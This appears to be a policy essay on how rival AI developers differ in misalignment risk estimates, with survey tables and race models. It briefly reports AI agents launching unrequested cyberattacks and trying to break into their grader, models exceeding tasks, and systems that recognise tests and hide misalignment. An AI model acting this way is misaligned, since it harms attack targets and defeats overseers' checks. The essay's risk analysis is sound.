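# Rival AI developers who disagree about misalignment risk, and how to verify competence rather than intent

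## Why a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe is not enough

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The worst outcome of misalignment is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a multinational review of the evidence on AI risks, defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The companies and states competing to build the most capable systems would all suffer from this, but their shared interest in avoiding it does not reliably make them careful or make agreement between them easy. Two rivals can fear the same catastrophe but differ tenfold in how likely they think it is, and a rival that takes the danger seriously can still be bad at preventing it. So a developer that worries about its competitors needs to know more than whether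 they keep their word.

### How a system comes to be misaligned

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of numerical weights until the system's outputs score well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers therefore cannot edit the weights to install a chosen goal, and that no one can say with certainty how a system would act in situations unlike its training.

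Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on an AI's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. Even when the reward is sound, a system can learn the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nothing in the agent's training would have revealed the mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that rewards shape what a system does but leave its reasons largely unknown, because many different goals produce the same behaviour. They add that the newest systems can often tell when someone is testing them.

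Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a person directs a system to do harm and the system complies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that misalignment is not the only way to lose control of AI. Most discussion of loss of control, however, concerns capable, misaligned systems that take over.

An incident in the summer of 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows the problem on a small scale. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) concedes that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm, no more misaligned than this one, could have done catastrophic damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's close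 competitor, which may be a reason to discount his account a little, but he also reports similar, less severe incidents at his own company. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had gone beyond their assigned tasks, according to Veiga (2026) in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

### The rivals

The rival developers are the few companies that train the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, which sells the chips most of them depend on, is also vocal. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the industry slow down together. Huamani (2026) records the responses in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. OpenAI's Sam Altman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk broadly agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg replied that each company should make its own technology safe, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang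 said that market forces were already doing that.

The United States and China are also competing over AI. President Trump has warned that regulation would help China, and he says that whichever nation leads on AI "wins". China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of "fearmongering", ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The complaint is weak evidence of how Chinese officials see the risk, because the essay also called for continued limits on China's chip purchases, and state media attacked the essay as a plan to contain China.

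The shared interest can produce agreements. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that after a summit in Washington that month, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Days later, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* places Meta and Nvidia at the White House meeting alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so companies on both sides of the slowdown dispute took part without having to agree on how large the danger is.

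### Unwilling, unconvinced, unable

An actor that wants to avoid a catastrophe may still make one more likely. It could do so for any of three reasons, and it matters a good deal which one applies.

A rival may be unwilling to keep its promises. A company could sign a pledge to limit its training runs and then secretly exceed the limit because it expects to profit. This is a matter of intent, and it is the only one of the three reasons that a shared interest affects at all. If both sides rank catastrophe as the worst outcome, neither will cause it on purpose. But either may still be tempted to cheat, because the winner alone gets the prize for arriving first, while the catastrophe is only a possibility and everyone would share it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if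 the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

A rival may doubt that the danger is large. Huang has called the worries "made up", according to Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Both men differ from Amodei in their risk estimates. A risk estimate is the probability an actor gives to a catastrophe from a stated course of action over a stated period. The action and period must be stated because someone who puts the risk from releasing one model next year at 1% may not disagree at all with someone who puts the risk from a century of AI at 10%. When estimates really do differ, a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe cannot close the gap, because the actors agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree about how likely it is.

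A rival may also be unable to manage the danger, whatever it believes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. At least the first two are matters of skill. OpenAI had publicly committed itself to safety work and still lost control of its agents. One incident does not prove poor management, since any developer at the frontier will meet surprises, but it does show that sincere concern does not guarantee control. Zuckerberg told critics that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely. The incentive is easy to grant, but whether each lab has the ability is a factual question, and a rival has no obvious way to check from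 outside.

### Two kinds of inspection

Nuclear power raises the same two worries, and separate inspections address them. A government might secretly divert plutonium or enriched uranium from its civilian programme to make weapons, or it might have no such plan but run its reactors badly.

Safeguards inspection addresses the first worry by checking for secret diversion or cheating by the party inspected. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare an operator's accounts of its nuclear material with their own measurements. They put seals and cameras on stores and take samples that can reveal undeclared work. The method assumes that the operator may be lying, and it makes lies hard to sustain. It reveals little about how well the staff run the reactor, so a plant with a badly trained crew and neglected pumps can pass if all its nuclear material matches the records.

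Safety review addresses the second by checking whether a willing party manages a danger well. The same agency sends teams of experienced specialists to power plants at the host government's request. They watch staff at work, go through maintenance records, question managers and compare what they find with the agency's safety standards. They then recommend changes, and a team returns later to check whether the plant made them. These reviews depend heavily on the host's candour. A host could probably hide a weapons programme fairly easily, since the visitors are not looking for one. But reviews need not be optional. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits its member states' safety oversight whether or not they ask for it.

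The proposal by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and rate the danger very high, belongs to the safeguards tradition. It would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, track the specialised chips needed for large runs, and give inspectors access to those chips, so that each party could be sure the others had no secret project. This is a serious answer to the problem of the unwilling. As for the unconvinced, Scher and colleagues mostly expect that other countries will sign once they understand the risks better, so their plan depends on the disagreement over risk being resolved first.

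### Two developers with the same values

Two developers who consider a catastrophe equally bad can still make different choices if they estimate its risk differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B each count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, in whatever units they like. Each is about to release a powerful system and could delay it for further safety work. The delay would halve the risk but mean a loss of 20. A believes the risk is 10%, and B believes it is 1%. Delaying reduces A's expected loss from catastrophe by 50, which is more than the 20 lost, so A has reason to delay. It reduces B's expected loss by only 5, so B has reason to release now.

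| | A (estimate 10%) | B (estimate 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if it goes ahead | 100 | 10 |
| Expected loss after a delay | 50 | 5 |
| Gain from the delay | 50 | 5 |
| Cost of the delay | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | waits | goes ahead |

The developers have the same values but act in opposite ways, and each acts sensibly given its own beliefs. In general, a developer should wait when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is its risk estimate, *r* the share of the risk that the delay removes, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of waiting. With these figures, a developer should wait if its risk estimate is above 4%.

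Stressing how terrible the catastrophe would be won't persuade B to delay, since B already counts the loss at the full 1,000. Better safety research wouldn't be enough either, because even a delay that removed the risk entirely would be worth only 10 to B, half of what B would lose by delaying. B would delay only if evidence raised its estimate of the probability of catastrophe above 4%, or if delaying meant losing much less. If the catastrophe would fall on both developers, A has good reason to be alarmed, because by A's estimate B is imposing an expected loss of 50 on each of them to avoid losing 20.

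Another developer, C, agrees with A that the risk is 10% and also accepts a loss of 20 to wait. But C's safety team is weak and its tests miss most of the faults, so the delay reduces the risk only to 9%, though C believes it is now 5%. C therefore gains 10 from a delay that loses it 20. An outsider who could see only release dates would class both A and C as careful, and could not tell B from a developer that shared A's fears, promised to wait and released anyway.

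One objection is that the stakes in the example are too low. If the catastrophe is human extinction, perhaps the loss should be 10,000, or far more. At 10,000 the dividing line drops to 0.4%, and A and B both wait. Scher and colleagues argue along these lines, pointing out that nuclear power and other industries take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that even someone who considers the danger probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore it. This seems right for precautions that sacrifice little, but some sacrifice far more than others. Altman has in mind progress that stays rapid but is slower than it could be, whereas Scher and colleagues contemplate a halt that might last decades and would postpone medical and economic benefits. As *c* grows the dividing line climbs again, and some people's estimates are well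 below 1%, so higher stakes don't guarantee that everyone ends up on the same side of the line.

The example does not show that A is right, either. If the true risk is 1%, A has spent 20 to gain 5, and if B did the same, the waste would double. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts consider loss of control implausible, because they think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, grant in *Against racing to AGI* that no decisive evidence can exist either way until sufficiently capable systems do. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which Rendall and colleagues cite, found it hard to justify extreme confidence that the existential risk from power-seeking AI is large, or that there is none. Calling a developer "unconvinced" therefore describes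 what it believes, without implying that it is mistaken. A cannot treat B as known to be wrong, and B has no record of past catastrophes and near misses from which to show that its 1% is right.

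## How far apart estimates of misalignment risk are, and why they stay apart

Developers A and B in the example were a factor of ten apart, but real estimates differ by much more. AI researchers use "p(doom)" for a personal probability that AI ends in existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists values from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, through about 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These numbers come from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, and they are imprecise and hard to compare. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, traces LeCun's figure to a post that put it below 1%, not at zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse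 of civilisation. A p(doom) also need not specify a date or separate misalignment from human misuse. Studies that ask everyone the same question are a better guide to how much people disagree.

### What AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part, or 2,778 people. Respondents to the first question below had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Separate random groups received the other three questions.

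| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI systems causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

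On the first question, 38% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%, as did between 41% and 51% on each of the other three. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates.

The last question comes closest to misalignment. Its median is twice that of the question about extinction from AI advances in general, even though extinction through loss of control is one form of that outcome and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the 2022 edition of the survey produced the same pattern, which suggests that naming a mechanism raises people's estimates. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower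 after they saw examples of the odds of rare events.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to answer them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of them assume an existential-risk point of view. If others who share his view also declined, the survey's estimates are too high, though nobody knows how many did. The survey is good evidence that a large part of the field doesn't dismiss the danger, but poor evidence for a figure of 5% rather than 2% or 15%.

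### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

People fill in surveys quickly, and they might agree more if they read each other's arguments and had time to think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a test of that idea in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, choosing them because they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The worried participants were specialists suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and discussing, and the median worried participant spent 31.

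At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap had narrowed from 250-fold to about 170-fold, and many participants said the arguments had not caused even the small changes they made. The lack of movement is more informative than the size of the gap, which is not evidence of how much experts in general disagree, because the organisers picked people for their disagreement.

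Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between their estimates. Both groups put the chance that AI will outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being in that time. But they disagreed about the pace of change. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

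These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants began from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also readier to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought that anyone who predicts a break with all precedent has to argue in steps, so this readiness may come from the participants' position rather than their temperament. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that it is a bad sign when an argument fails to persuade people selected for their accuracy. On balance, I think the second point is the stronger warning, but good forecasters earned their records on questions with precedents, and this question has none.

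### Two panels from 2025 and 2026

The institute now also runs a standing panel that makes forecasts every month. It had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the probability is 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates. So part of the disagreement about risk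 comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. The survey covered 24 risks over the following five years, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. On average, they gave AI misalignment a 9% chance of causing catastrophe if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, and a chance 8 percentage points higher without new precautions.

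Saeri and colleagues' figure of 9% in five years may not conflict with the standing panel's 0.08% to 1% by 2030, because the two use different thresholds for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted any harm above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people.

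| Who, and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecasters, spring 2023 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical forecasters, spring 2023 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | by 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI authors, autumn 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% |
| Standing panel, mid-2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | by 2100 | 2% |
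| Standing panel, mid-2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | by 2100 | 10% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025, with precautions | Misalignment causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2025–2030 | 9% (mean) |

Combining rows like these produces numbers with no clear meaning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe when states race to build superintelligence. It supports this figure with a 5% median for extinction, an older survey's 31% for "bad or extremely bad" outcomes, and the finding that 38% to 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. That last range is a share of researchers, not a probability of catastrophe. The 15% is usable as an assumption in a model but is not a measurement.

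### What developers and governments say

The heads of American labs have mostly described the danger in words rather than numbers. Scher and colleagues (November 2025) quote Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Musk calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Amodei has given a number, a 10–25% chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on a civilisation-wide scale. His estimate covers misuse as well as misalignment and has no time frame.

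Some current and former staff give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that in September 2026 Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without specifying a time frame. Neither figure is directly comparable with Amodei's, because the three men were not answering the same question.

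Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down.

Chinese views of the risk are harder to determine. ABC News reported that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a security forum in Beijing in September 2026 that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI, but that is a view about diplomacy and is little evidence of what he thinks about loss of control. Chinese engineers have been more specific. People from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), alongside people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.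 The document treats loss of control as a research priority and describes systems that undermine human control as a present difficulty for safety testing. However, the contributors all signed as individuals, and the document contains no shared probability estimate.

Surveys provide little evidence of what Chinese developers believe about misalignment risk. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, but that group isn't limited to China, and expecting AI sooner doesn't imply a high estimate of its risk. An American developer therefore has to rely on statements to judge its Chinese rivals' views, without a distribution of estimates like the one for AI authors.

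Safety frameworks might reveal more, since they commit their authors to particular checks. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by a Geneva security-policy centre, finds the major powers converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that escape their operators' control. It concedes that the fourth is the most debated. The rules it lists bear this out:

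- The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the consultancy Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release.
- G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, increases scrutiny as a system's capabilities cross set thresholds.
- Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary pre-release access for the government, and centres on cybersecurity.
- California's law SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents, including loss of control.

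Most of these measures concern what a system can do, whereas misalignment concerns what it would do unasked. A developer that thinks misalignment is far-fetched can still have good reason to run every capability test on the list, because a human criminal could misuse the same capabilities. Developers' agreement on testing is therefore weak evidence that they agree about misalignment.

### Stated estimates and implied ones

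A developer can easily misstate its risk estimate, so an outsider might prefer to infer it from the developer's behaviour. In the earlier example, a developer should wait if its estimate is above 4%. If it says its estimate is higher than that but releases anyway, it may secretly believe the risk is lower.

Going ahead implies a low estimate of the risk only if delay would do as much good as in the example, where waiting halved the risk. With competition, going ahead is compatible with almost any estimate. If rivals will press on regardless, and one developer's delay removes only a twentieth of the risk, the dividing line is 20 / (0.05 × 1,000), or 40%. A developer that sincerely puts the risk at 25% would then go ahead. Gan (2026) presents a more elaborate model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in which three labs keep racing even though full speed carries a 75%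 chance of catastrophe. He takes that figure from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Costly restraint is better evidence, though still ambiguous. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause may reflect real alarm, but it also followed an embarrassing incident and came when, as ABC News points out, leading labs wanted public favour before selling shares. The American government's conduct is no easier to interpret. Trump speaks of a hoax, while a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates some of the companies' models. Concern about hackers would be reason enough for those evaluations, even without any concern about misalignment.

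### Why the gap persists

People who disagree about aircraft safety can count crashes, but there is no such count for AI catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that no standard method exists for calculating the risk without one. Each person estimating the risk therefore has to combine guesses about how fast AI will advance, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope.

Tests of AI systems could in principle take the place of an accident record, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that systems that recognise a test may understate their abilities or conceal misalignment. A clean result can even widen disagreement about the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound system passes a test 95% of the time. One observer puts the chance of misalignment at 20% and thinks a misaligned system would recognise the test and pass 90%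 of the time. A pass lowers this observer's estimate only to 19%. Another observer starts at 1% and thinks a misaligned system would pass only 10% of the time, so the same pass lowers that estimate to about 0.1%. Both observers have updated correctly, but the ratio between their estimates has grown from 20 to about 180.

Looking inside the system would help, but when Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, only 20% thought it more likely than not that users would be able to learn an AI's true reasons for its choices by 2028.

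People also picture AI differently. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two groups. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group also knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to stay switched on and gain power. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

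Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, in which case reading about the subject should reduce it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Stronger evidence against this explanation comes from the institute's experiment, in which the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views.

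Self-interest also helps keep the estimates apart. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, and Trump sees AI as both a source of economic growth and a contest with China, so both have reasons to see the danger as small. The labs that warn of the danger have motives too. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside harms that AI already does, for instance in war. None of this shows who is right, but it lets each side discount what the other says, and even sincere beliefs may have formed because they were convenient.

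### Whether evidence will close it

Brief attempts to persuade people have had mixed results. Field had participants read one of four articles, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story, and found no clear change in their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% among 89 people at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. These people had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than most experts.

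Future events might narrow the disagreement more than arguments do. The Forecasting Research Institute had its two groups look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that theory had not persuaded them but that real demonstrations of this kind would change their views. They would also take notice of new lethal technologies and of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years passed without such abilities appearing, and they cared most about progress in alignment research. Yet the participants' own forecasts implied that answering one of these top questions would close only about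 5% of the gap between the two groups.

Probability theory gives a reason to expect something like this. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A sceptic at 0.12% must therefore think that any event that would raise their estimate to 20% is very unlikely, with at most a 0.6% chance of happening. Such an event could still happen, and the gap would then narrow quickly.

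The attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 were at least a partial demonstration of the kind sceptics had asked for. But people can interpret such a warning in opposite ways. Some members of the standing panel expect smaller disasters to bring protective rules before a very large one happens, so an incident that leads to a pause in training and a White House accord may reassure them. Someone who doubts that society will respond well sees the same incident as a step towards catastrophe.

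Track records could also settle whom to trust, but so far they have not. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and specialists made predictions on 172 questions, and 38 of these now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall and that both underestimated AI progress.

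Evidence seems to bring people together on that last subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the standing panel's forecasts from summer 2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. People who agree that AI will matter enormously may still disagree about whether it will be dangerous. But the sceptics' low risk estimates for this century rested partly on expecting slow progress, and evidence could narrow that part of the disagreement.

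Scientific panels have also narrowed the dispute. The Singapore document, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, records agreement on which problems deserve research, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out the evidence on loss of control and how experts disagree about it. Neither gives a probability that a sceptical developer would have to accept. But people who disagree about how likely the risk is often agree on what should be done about it. In 2023, 70% of the AI authors who answered the question wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. The Delphi experts assigned the greatest responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose systems and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In Field's survey, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that such risks are generally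 overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both opinions.

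## How different risk estimates change a race

In the earlier example, developers A and B each compared going ahead with waiting, without considering what the other would do in the meantime. In a race, a developer also has to consider what happens if it waits and its rival goes first. In most models of AI races, all developers agree about the danger. In the few where they can disagree, a developer's opinion of its rival's safety can matter more than its opinion of the danger in general.

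*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later authors often start from, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down but makes its AI more likely to be safe, and only the winner's care affects the risk of disaster. Each team cuts corners until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra chance of disaster. Hostility between the teams makes disaster more likely, and adding more teams usually does too. The model assumes that all the teams agree on how dangerous a given shortcut is.

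### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reduces the race to a choice between going first and letting the rival go first. The winner gets a prize worth *V* and pays *I* to deploy its system. With probability π the system is safe. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each developer *D*, whichever of them deployed it. In the simplest version the winner takes all, and a developer's expected payoffs are:

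- Going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival go first: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when the developer compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and π is 0.8 for both developers. Each wants to go first if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5, because the prize has to cover an expected loss of 20 from catastrophe as well as the 10 spent. If the prize is worth 20, going first has an expected value of −14 and letting the rival go first has −20. Both developers would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the rival go first. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region, since doubling *D* raises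 the top to 62.5 and leaves the bottom at 12.5.

This result depends heavily on the winner taking everything. With the same numbers, if the loser were guaranteed 40% of the prize, neither developer would race until the prize reached 62.5, which is also when deployment becomes worthwhile for the two developers together. Tan therefore favours agreements to share the gains. Tan also proposes a deposit of twice *D*, which a developer would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate, but admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, the loser keeps something and the pressure to race is weaker than in the simplest version.

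A developer that doubts the danger needs little pressure from a rival to deploy. One that believes its system is 99% safe would deploy for a prize of about 11.1 even without a rival, and an equally safe rival lowers that threshold only to about 10.1. For a developer that believes its system is 80% safe, a rival lowers the threshold from 37.5 to 12.5. An assurance that the rival will wait therefore matters a great deal to a developer that fears catastrophe, but hardly at all to one that doesn't.

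### The premium for trusting oneself

Developers may also think they are safer than their rivals. Write π_self for the chance of safe deployment that a developer gives itself, and π_rival for the chance it gives its rival. Letting the rival go first now carries more risk than going first, so the catastrophe no longer cancels. With the winner still taking all, the advantage of going first becomes:

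π_self × *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is what Tan calls the "saviour premium", the value a developer puts on keeping a less safe rival from deploying first. Suppose each developer rates its own safety at 0.8 and the other's at 0.75. The premium is then 5, which offsets half the cost of deploying, and racing starts at a prize of 6.25. They can't both be the safer one. If both are really at 0.8, slight unwarranted distrust on each side has halved the prize at which racing starts.

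The premium also grows with the size of the catastrophe. If *D* is 200, the premium rises to 10, and each developer would go first even if the prize were worthless. Fear of a larger catastrophe therefore makes developers race sooner if each trusts its own safety more than its rival's, but has no effect on when they race if each trusts both equally.

Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several AI leaders. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Musk presented xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, and Altman has described American-led AI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Altman's argument is at least partly about who would hold power rather than who is better at preventing accidents. All three also backed the joint slowdown, which is consistent with the premium because a developer can prefer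 going first to going second and still prefer that everyone wait.

A disagreement about the general level of risk doesn't create a premium by itself. Suppose one developer thinks every frontier system is 80% safe and another, the sceptic, thinks every system is 99% safe. Their risk estimates differ twentyfold, but each thinks its rival's system is as safe as its own, so neither gains anything extra by going first. The premium appears once the sceptic takes fewer precautions because it thinks the risk is low. The worried developer notices, lowers its estimate of the sceptic's system to, say, 72% safe, and wants to deploy first. The sceptic's low risk estimate then speeds up the race because the sceptic deploys early and its rival tries to deploy even earlier.

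### What an inspection does to the premium

If mistaken distrust speeds up a race, an inspection that corrects it should slow the race down. Suppose a developer at 0.8 believes its rival is at 0.75, and inspectors then establish the rival's true figure. A real inspection wouldn't produce such an exact number, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

| Rival's chance of safe deployment | Premium for going first | Prize at which racing starts |
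|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −20 | 37.5 |
| 0.85 | −5 | 18.75 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 0.75 (belief before the inspection) | 5 | 6.25 |
| 0.72 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0 |

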